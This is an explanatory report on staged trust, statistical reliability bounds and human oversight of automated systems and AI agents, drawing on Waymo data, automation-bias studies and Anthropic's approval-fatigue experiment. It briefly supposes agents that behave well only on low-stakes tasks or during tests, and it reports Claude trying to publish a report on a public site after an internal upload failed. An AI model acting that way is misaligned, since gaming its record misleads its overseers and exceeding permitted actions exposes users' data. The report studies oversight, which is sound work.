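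If something goes wrong, the DMV can reduce the fleet, the area or the hours of operation, or require the manufacturer to put a test driver back in the car. For example, it can respond to a fault in heavy rain by keeping the cars off the road when it rains. It must normally give 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately if there is an imminent hazard. To have a restriction lifted, the manufacturer must show how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV can also suspend or revoke the permit. It suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023, under the earlier rules.

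### How training changes the stage

A permit or software setting limits what a machine may do, but it does not determine how carefully people supervise it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare two US air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to intercept them, and they have similar modes. A person can identify each radar contact or leave this to the system. The system can pick out threats and wait for a person to engage them, or fire by itself unless a person stops it.

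Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing Patriot's default because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Training relied more on rote drills than on judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews further reason to trust it. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was not set to fire automatically, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. Officially, the system acted only after approval, but the person approving the attack did not catch the mistake. Kahn and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

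The Navy gives people a larger part in identifying contacts. Several qualified sailors are involved, and they can identify a contact manually even when AEGIS is in an autonomous mode. Their training also warns them that equipment can fail. But in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, already fighting Iranian ships, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending.

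A few incidents in different wars cannot show which approach is safer. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, so it may not describe how the Vincennes crew had trained. The Patriot cases do show that a system can officially be at the approval stage while its operators treat it as if it already acted alone. If an organisation then uses their approvals as evidence for moving the system to the next stage, that evidence partly reflects how much the operators trust the system.

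### Trust levels for individual skills

An AI agent may do many kinds of work, so a single trust level for the whole agent would be too crude. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, propose giving each skill its own level. At *shadow* the agent drafts an action but never carries it out. At *assist* a person approves each draft. At *autonomous-sampled* the agent acts and a person checks a sample, and at *full* it acts freely, subject to later audits. Even during a single call, a sales agent could work at *full* when deciding whether a potential customer is worth pursuing and at *shadow* when drafting contract terms.

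The company would store the level in the file that describes the skill and keep the file in a version-control system, which records every change, so an auditor could see who raised the level and when. Only a person could raise the level. A simple program with fixed rules could lower it after a severe fall in performance, but the AI agents could not edit it. The check on the level would run in ordinary software at the point where the agent's actions reach outside systems, so it would still apply to an agent that ignored its instructions.

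The check controls whether the agent may use a skill, but not what the agent does with it, a gap Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge. An agent with permission to email customers could send them the wrong price list. Agents may also revise a skill's instructions as they learn from results, while its trust level stays the same. A skill could therefore earn the full level with one set of instructions and then operate with another.

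Larsen and Moghaddam also do not specify how results should raise or lower a level, except that severe failures lower it. With a simple rule, such as promotion after 200 consecutive approvals, the wholesaler could end up promoting a skill fastest when the buyer approves everything without reading it. They judge a trial's success mainly by how long it takes to reach full autonomy, and check that against how often performance falls or the company has to reverse a change. This gives managers a reason to promote a skill before rare failures have had time to appear. The proposal is a position paper, and they have not yet tested it against other designs.

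### From small tasks to large ones

Every staged method assumes that good conduct at one stage is evidence of good conduct at the next. This assumption can fail when the next stage brings larger tasks. Longer tasks give errors more chances to occur. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and nothing corrects the mistakes, a five-step task succeeds about 95% of the time and a 100-step task only about 37%. Large orders may also involve work that small ones never require, such as negotiating a discount or committing the company to a year's supply.

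A system might also behave differently when more is at stake. A fraudster can repay several small loans to obtain a large one, then disappear with the money. An agent that could tell important tasks from unimportant ones might build a similarly misleading record by behaving well only on the unimportant ones.

The Patriot missile system is only a partial example of the problem, because the conditions changed rather than the size of the task. Crews trusted it in 2003 partly because of its success in 1991, but that success did not show that it could reliably identify coalition aircraft in another war.

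An organisation can test the system on large tasks before giving it authority over them. The purchasing program could draft large orders in shadow mode while it sends small ones by itself. California similarly requires test miles on real roads in the conditions that the manufacturer wants to add. Both methods give more relevant evidence than extrapolating from easy cases, but a limited trial may still miss rare failures.

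The other reply is to cap how much the system can lose at each stage. Suppose the purchasing program can spend $5,000 a day, with a review every evening, and the wholesaler eventually wants it to spend $80,000. If the wholesaler raises the cap to $80,000 at once, a fault that appears with larger orders could cost the whole $80,000 before the evening review. If it tries $20,000 first, a fault that appears at that level costs at most $20,000. But a fault that appears only above $20,000 can still cost up to $80,000 once the cap is raised. The wholesaler should therefore never set a cap higher than it can afford to lose, however good the program's record is.

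The cap also has to be kept where the program cannot change it, as with Google's separate control system at each data centre. It has a drawback even when nothing goes wrong, because it blocks good $50,000 orders as well as bad ones.

Caps work less well when a single action can do serious harm. California can limit a company to ten cars, which reduces the number of crashes but not their severity. NASA can shorten a rover's drive, but the rover can still get stuck in sand. Larsen and Moghaddam would still require approval for sensitive actions, such as legal commitments and hiring decisions, however well the agent had done elsewhere. For the wholesaler, that might mean the buyer still signs every year-long supply contract herself, even if the program has never sent a bad order.

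## How much evidence a claim of reliability needs

Suppose the purchasing program has sent 1,000 orders without a bad one, and the wholesaler wants to know how many bad ones to expect. The wholesaler can work out how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but it cannot assume the rate is zero. A program that averages one bad order in 5,000 would have an 82% chance of producing the same clean record.

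### Records without failures

Let p be the probability that any one action is harmful. Assume that p stays the same throughout and that the actions are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. Each action then has a 1 − p chance of being harmless, and n actions in a row have a (1 − p)^n chance of all being harmless. That chance shrinks as p rises. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which the chance has fallen to 5%:

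(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 harmless actions, the failure rate could therefore still be 0.3%. At that rate, an AI agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would take 30 harmful ones. If the wholesaler promoted its program after 200 consecutive sound orders, the program's failure rate could be as high as 1.5%, or four to five bad orders among the 300 it sends each day.

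People call this limit a bound "with 95% confidence", meaning that if the true rate were above 0.3%, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 0.3% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how good the program seemed before anyone tested it.

A single failure raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so one bad order in 1,000 raises it from 0.3% to 0.47%. Even a good program can easily have that one failure. A program with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a third of the 0.3% the wholesaler wants to show, has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 orders without a bad one. To have a 90% chance, its true failure rate would need to be about 0.01%.

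The formula also determines how long a trial must last. Showing that a system fails less than once in a given period requires running it for about three such periods without a failure. For example, it takes three days without a harmful action to show a rate below one a day, and three years at the same pace to show a rate below one a year.

### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. If each mile is a trial, a self-driving fleet would need to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

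Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate is 20% lower, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is lower at all. Over that distance, the expected number of deaths is about 124 at the human rate and 99 at the cars' rate, and luck alone could easily move the second figure by 10 in either direction. If the true rate were only 5% lower, they would need to drive 215 billion miles.

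| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Failure-free miles needed to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles needed to estimate such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles needed to show that cars with a 20% lower rate are better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

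If nobody died in the 50,000 driverless miles that California requires, the vehicles' true death rate could still be about 5,500 times that of human drivers. Injuries and minor crashes are common enough that their rates can be compared with those of human drivers much sooner.

### What Waymo's record can settle

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers on similar roads in the same areas:

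| Severity of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Death | No separate figure | No separate figure | Not yet tested |

The evidence on injuries is strong. The percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have been in over 1,000. The result has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison at 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes.

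Human drivers often fail to report crashes, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward when comparing it with its own. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), avoided that adjustment in *Rise of the machines*. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its rate was 68% below that of human drivers, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%, and it had 81% fewer injury crashes. The choice of crashes was subjective and Waymo supplied the mileage data, but this different method produced a result for injuries similar to Waymo's own.

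Averages can hide large differences between cities. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. They also counted just three Waymo crashes with cyclists, so the rate could have been anywhere from 62% below the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo's longer record is more informative about cyclists, with 9 crashes that injured them against an expected 65.

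The figure for serious crashes rests on only about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Luck is still unlikely to explain the gap, because even a fleet that averaged 9 in the long run would rarely have as few as 3. The count may be slightly low, since Waymo lists a crash's severity as unknown if it cannot get the police report in time.

It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo says it has too few miles to test deaths separately, and it counts them together with serious injuries. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only to miles without a death. It also uses a death rate for all American roads, while Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas with little snow. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers on comparable roads were in about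 one fatal crash per 45 million miles. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of driving that far without a fatal crash.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) appeared in January, before the IIHS study. The claim in its title still holds for deaths, but it is too sweeping for injury crashes on the streets where Waymo already operates. It also holds for other companies, because they do not publish enough mileage for outsiders to calculate their crash rates. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and says the present reporting system could not keep track of a large expansion.

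### Failures too rare to test for

Some software has to be far more reliable than a driver. Suppose a flight-control computer is allowed at most one failure per billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years for one computer and more than 340 years for a thousand running at the same time.

Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish such low failure rates. They also rejected two apparent ways around the problem. One is to predict reliability from how failures become rarer as developers fix faults, but this still requires too much testing.

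Another approach is to have separate teams write two versions of the program, so that one can still work when the other fails. If each version fails once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in 100 million. Testers could then establish this low rate by showing that each version fails no more than once in 10,000 uses, which is much easier to test. But the same difficult case may cause both versions to fail. If the second version fails on just 1% of the cases where the first fails, both will fail together once in a million uses, a hundred times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates, because testers would have to observe enough joint failures to measure how often they happen, and joint failures are too rare for that.

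*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about ultra-high dependability in 1993. It also notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest".

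A program may run for a billion hours without failing, but nobody can know that from a few years of tests. Confidence in it has to come partly from elsewhere, such as mathematical proofs about the code or a simple backup that engineers can check completely.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Bayesian inference combines such evidence with a test record. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. If the record contains few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which an assessor can rarely justify in every detail.

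Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what she can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate meets some target. The calculation then uses the prior that gives the least confidence in the final claim, chosen from all the priors that fit her statement.

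Suppose the wholesaler wants to be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of orders are bad. After running simulations, it is 90% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.001%. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 0.001%, the worst rate that the wholesaler's belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above 0.3%, where the program is too unreliable but the problem is hardest to detect.

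The odds that the program is good start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, or 95%. A good program has a 99.8% chance of sending 250 orders without a bad one, and an unreliable program has a 47% chance. A clean record of 250 orders therefore multiplies the odds by 99.8/47, or about 2.1, and brings them to 19 to 1. Without the prior, the wholesaler needed about 1,000 clean orders. If it had started only 10% confident that the program was good, it would have needed about 1,720.

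Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

The reduction in testing comes entirely from the prior belief. A company that was already 95% confident would need no tests. The method guards against assumptions the assessor has not stated, but it cannot correct her if she is too confident in those she has stated, and a developer seeking approval has a reason to be confident. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the assessor's original target, however much testing is done. If she has no prior evidence that the failure rate is below 0.001%, a million orders without a failure will not produce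 a bound of 0.0001%.

Good prior evidence is particularly hard to find for systems that learn from data. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that most established ways of gaining confidence in a design don't work for machine learning. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simpler safety systems around the learned part, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. In the wholesaler's case, engineers could fully check a daily spending cap. That would justify strong confidence that the program cannot overspend, but not that it orders the right screws.

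### When a clean record misleads

The simple bound treats every action as an independent trial, but an agent's actions often succeed or fail together. Suppose the program sends its 1,000 orders in 50 batches of 20, and one faulty stock file would spoil a whole batch. The wholesaler has in effect run 50 trials, so the bound is about 6% rather than 0.3%. A company that tests a thousand copies of an agent on similar tasks has the same problem, because the copies share faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to such cases and has the assessor state how confident she is that one failure makes the next more or less likely.

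Future cases may also differ from those in the record. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that entered a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 because of a routing error, although it was not qualified to drive on one. It stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. A car that cannot continue may be right to stop on a quiet street, but stopping on a freeway is far more dangerous.

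Discarding the whole record whenever conditions change would be wasteful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes giving the older evidence less weight and combining it with evidence from the new setting. For example, the wholesaler might count 1,000 clean orders for screws as 200 when the program starts buying paint. If the program then sends 400 clean orders for paint, the bound is about 3/600, or 0.5%. This bound depends heavily on the weight, so the wholesaler would need a reason to believe that an order for screws is one-fifth as informative about paint buying as an order for paint.

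Updates raise the same question about the system itself. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. If the wholesaler's program sends 300 orders a day and is updated every 20 working days, each version will send at most 6,000 orders. Even if a version made no errors, those orders would show only that its failure rate was below 0.05%, or about one bad order every seven working days. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few for each release. Its figures therefore describe the service over several years better than the version on the road today. The company also assesses each release before using it, so the case for a new version depends on both that assessment and the old miles. Even without updates, the wholesaler would need a way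 to notice changes in performance after approval.

A system may behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Repeating the same tests would have produced more misleadingly low readings. An agent that can distinguish a trial from real work raises the same concern, even if nobody designed it to cheat. Companies can make trials look more like real work or check a random sample of real actions, but they cannot use a formula to correct for a difference they have not discovered.

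People may change their behaviour during a trial. If the buyer reads every order carefully because her manager is watching, the record reflects her work as well as the program's. The upper bound on the failure rate also covers only the failures that someone notices, so if reviewers overlook half of the bad orders, the true bound is twice as high.

### Tasks with many steps

If a task has n steps, each with an independent probability p of success, the probability that all of them succeed is p^n. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds at 95% of steps. Its chance of completing a 20-step task is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To complete 95% of such tasks, it would need to succeed at about 99.7% of steps.

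The calculation can underestimate the chance of success if the agent corrects its mistakes. If it corrects four out of five, 1% of steps end in an uncorrected error, and the chance of completing all 20 steps rises to about 82%.

The formula p^n can also mislead when the steps are not independent. If failures cluster in the same runs, more of the other runs are free of errors, so the agent can complete more tasks than the formula predicts. Alenezi nevertheless calls p^n an upper bound in practice, because errors are often correlated and can cascade. Suppose a corrupted file makes all 20 steps fail in 5% of runs, and every step succeeds in the rest. The agent then succeeds at 95% of steps and completes 95% of its tasks. If each of the 20 steps instead fails in a different 5% of runs, every run contains a failure and the agent completes no tasks. An agent with a 95% success rate per step could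 therefore complete anywhere from none to 95% of its tasks. The formula can also be too optimistic if testers measured the per-step rate on short tasks and the agent makes more mistakes as tasks grow longer.

Testing whole tasks is safer than testing single steps because the steps within a task do not have to be independent. By the zero-failure bound, 59 complete runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the agent completes at least 95% of its 20-step tasks. Those runs contain 1,180 steps. Testing single steps would take almost the same effort, since the agent would need to get about 1,170 right in a row to support a rate of 99.7%. The whole runs must still be independent of one another and typical of future work.

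## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Much of the evidence about a system's reliability depends on how attentive its reviewers are. Psychologists studied such people in industrial plants and cockpits long before anyone had to approve an AI agent's actions.

### Rare work for people out of practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. She was writing about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator took over in abnormal conditions. Designers often automated these plants because they thought operators unreliable, but they left operators all the tasks the designers did not know how to automate, which tended to be rare and difficult.

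Operators also lost the practice that such tasks require. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. This skill fades with disuse, so a veteran who has spent years watching a computer may perform like a novice when she takes over. By then something has probably gone wrong with the plant, and she needs more skill than usual. She also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one, but an emergency rarely allows that time.

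The wholesaler's buyer would face the same difficulty if a supplier went bankrupt and she had to place a week's orders herself. She at least spent years ordering before the program arrived, but her successor will have learned the job by approving the program's orders. Bainbridge reported a similar concern, that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

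Monitoring is hard even for people who keep their skills. Bainbridge cites research showing that highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators log readings to hold their attention, but operators can write down the numbers without taking them in.

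Her remedies include letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift and giving them practice on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work. The wholesaler could have the buyer place one day's orders each week before she sees the program's suggestions. This would take time, but it would also produce independent orders to compare with the program's, as in shadow mode.

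Bainbridge's argument is strongest where stopping is dangerous, as with an aircraft in flight. Where a shutdown is simple and inexpensive, she recommends making it automatic, so nobody has to take over at short notice. The wholesaler, for example, can stop ordering for a day.

### Complacency and automation bias

A decade later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people watch a machine while they are busy with something else. In four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator, forty people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially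 worse at noticing the routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied.

When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. The complacency therefore seems to have required divided attention. This is compatible with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, since no session lasted longer than that and a short experiment has to include many more malfunctions than a well-run plant would have. A buyer who approves orders between phone calls is closer to the busy group, so she is likely to watch the program less closely if it performs steadily for months.

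People can also make mistakes when a machine gives them bad instructions. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured two kinds of mistake. An omission error is failing to act because an automated aid gave no warning, and a commission error is following an aid's wrong instruction despite other evidence. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes how eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Over eight simulated flights, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone.

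Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. On average they still missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

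Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the difference as an alarming sign for cockpit design. But students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer right on the other 12. The aid was therefore useful if every event mattered equally, but it would have done more harm than good if mistakes on those 12 had been twice as serious as mistakes on the rest.

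The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, yet they still relied on it too much. Those who thought it failed more often made fewer mistakes, but distrusting a machine does not guarantee that someone will check it.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Professionals make these mistakes too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) as the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

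| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare correct advice with incorrect advice, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. Correct suggestions probably helped some of them reach the right answer, and if so, the harm from wrong suggestions is smaller than the drop in the table. The product was also imaginary, and few hospitals would keep using one that was wrong on 30% of images. Rarer errors might do less damage in total but be harder to notice, because radiologists would have less reason to expect them.

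*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated it as normal in 19 of 30 both times. Experience protected readers more here than in the mammogram study, though with so few readers the difference may be chance.

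*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In a pathology study, an AI assistant improved overall performance but misled readers on hard cases, much as the aid did with Skitka's students. Five radiology societies warn in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that automation bias can make people less able to oversee these tools.

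### Anthropic's planted command

Someone using an AI agent may have to approve dozens of actions in an afternoon. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as such requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often people refuse a dangerous request and whether they refuse less often as a session goes on.

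A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

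Only 143 testers refused it, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, a classifier that examines each action the agent proposes and blocks those that appear irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The check blocked 89% of them, and did as well late in a session as early. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown:

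| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A human reviewer would have been most useful on the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, but testers refused only six of them, or about 5%. If people and software had failed independently, testers would have refused about 16. The commands that the software missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Adding these testers to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

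Anthropic also reports that, in ordinary work, users of the product approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands. Without an automated check, these users may have no check at all.

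By itself, the 97% approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, so users who approve 97% may be refusing too many. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably safe. The planted command is better evidence because users should always have refused it.

That experiment has weaknesses too. Anthropic again had a commercial interest in the result, because it wanted to interrupt users less often. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and developers working on their own projects might read more carefully. But people may be slow to act even when they could be hurt. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. Those drivers may have assumed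 that a carmaker would keep them safe, just as Anthropic's testers may have assumed that a test environment was harmless.

The fall from 17% to 5% may also have more than one cause. Testers who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth sooner, so the late group may have included more careless people. Unless the vendor chose at random when to show the dangerous command, the two figures cannot separate the effect of tiredness from differences between the testers.

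A more serious gap is that Anthropic does not report how often the check blocked safe commands in the experiment. Software that blocked every command would also have caught all the dangerous ones, but it would have been useless. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but that figure does not show how many of the blocks were necessary.

To support the experiment, Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, and the safety systems may have flagged different kinds of session in each group.

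Approving actions one by one seems to be a poor way to catch a rare dangerous one, even if real developers do much better than the testers did. If developers caught three times as many of these commands, they would still miss about 60%. The comparison with the automated check is less certain, because Anthropic built the check and chose the type of command to test it on.

On 14 August 2026, the check became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most other Claude apps. Claude Code still goes back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users will therefore see fewer but harder requests and have less practice at judging them, much as Bainbridge predicted.

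### How missed faults flatter a record

If reviewers catch 13.6% of faults, the true number is about seven times the number they catch. If the buyer performs no better than Anthropic's testers and finds three bad orders among 1,000, the program has probably sent about 22. If she finds none, the upper limit on its failure rate is 2.2% rather than the 0.3% that the zero-failure formula would give. At 300 orders a day, that raises the limit from roughly one bad order a day to six or seven.

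Fatigue can also make a program appear to improve. Suppose a program consistently gets 1% of orders wrong, so each batch of 10,000 contains 100 bad ones. A fresh buyer who catches 17% of them records 17 errors. Months later, when she catches only 5%, she records five. Recorded errors have fallen by about 70%, although the program's error rate hasn't changed. A manager who promotes the program on this evidence reduces review further because the buyer is catching fewer errors.

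The wholesaler cannot assume Anthropic's 13.6% applies to it, because spotting a destructive command differs from spotting an order for too many screws. It can measure its own figure by slipping bad orders into the buyer's queue. If she catches five of 20, her detection rate is about 25%, though with so few trials it could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. The true number of faults would then be between two and eleven times the number she records. If she catches 25 of 100, the range narrows to between three and six times. The estimate is only good if the planted orders are about as hard to spot as real bad ones.

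Stock shortages, returns and complaints provide a separate count of errors. This count comes late, but it does not rely on the buyer having paid attention when she approved the order.

### When code arrives faster than people can read it

The number of requests depends on how much an organisation asks its systems to produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague usually reviews before the author merges it. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

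The company reached its target after ten months. By then developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had doubled. Over the same rollout, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

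Reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures do not prove that they became careless. He and colleagues also found that AI-written pull requests drew slightly more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author, and took about 20% longer from first human review to completion. Reviewers may have been concentrating on the changes that needed closer attention.

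The quality measures offer limited reassurance. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or human review may never have caught much. But people only undo faults they notice, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. A year of stable figures is stronger evidence against a sudden collapse in quality than against a slow decline.

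The company was an unusually enthusiastic user of AI with no limit on spending, but reviewers elsewhere are also under pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-written pull requests received no review at all, and another in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code.

### What makes review better

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single actions, which suggests that people engage more with plans. Users see a plan once, before the work starts, and can compare the agent's stated goal with what they wanted. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste rather than safety, so the 39% does not show that users catch more dangerous mistakes this way. A sound plan can also lead to a harmful step. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report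 on a public code-sharing site, which nobody reading a plan to upload the report would have foreseen. Plan review therefore works best alongside automatic limits on single actions.

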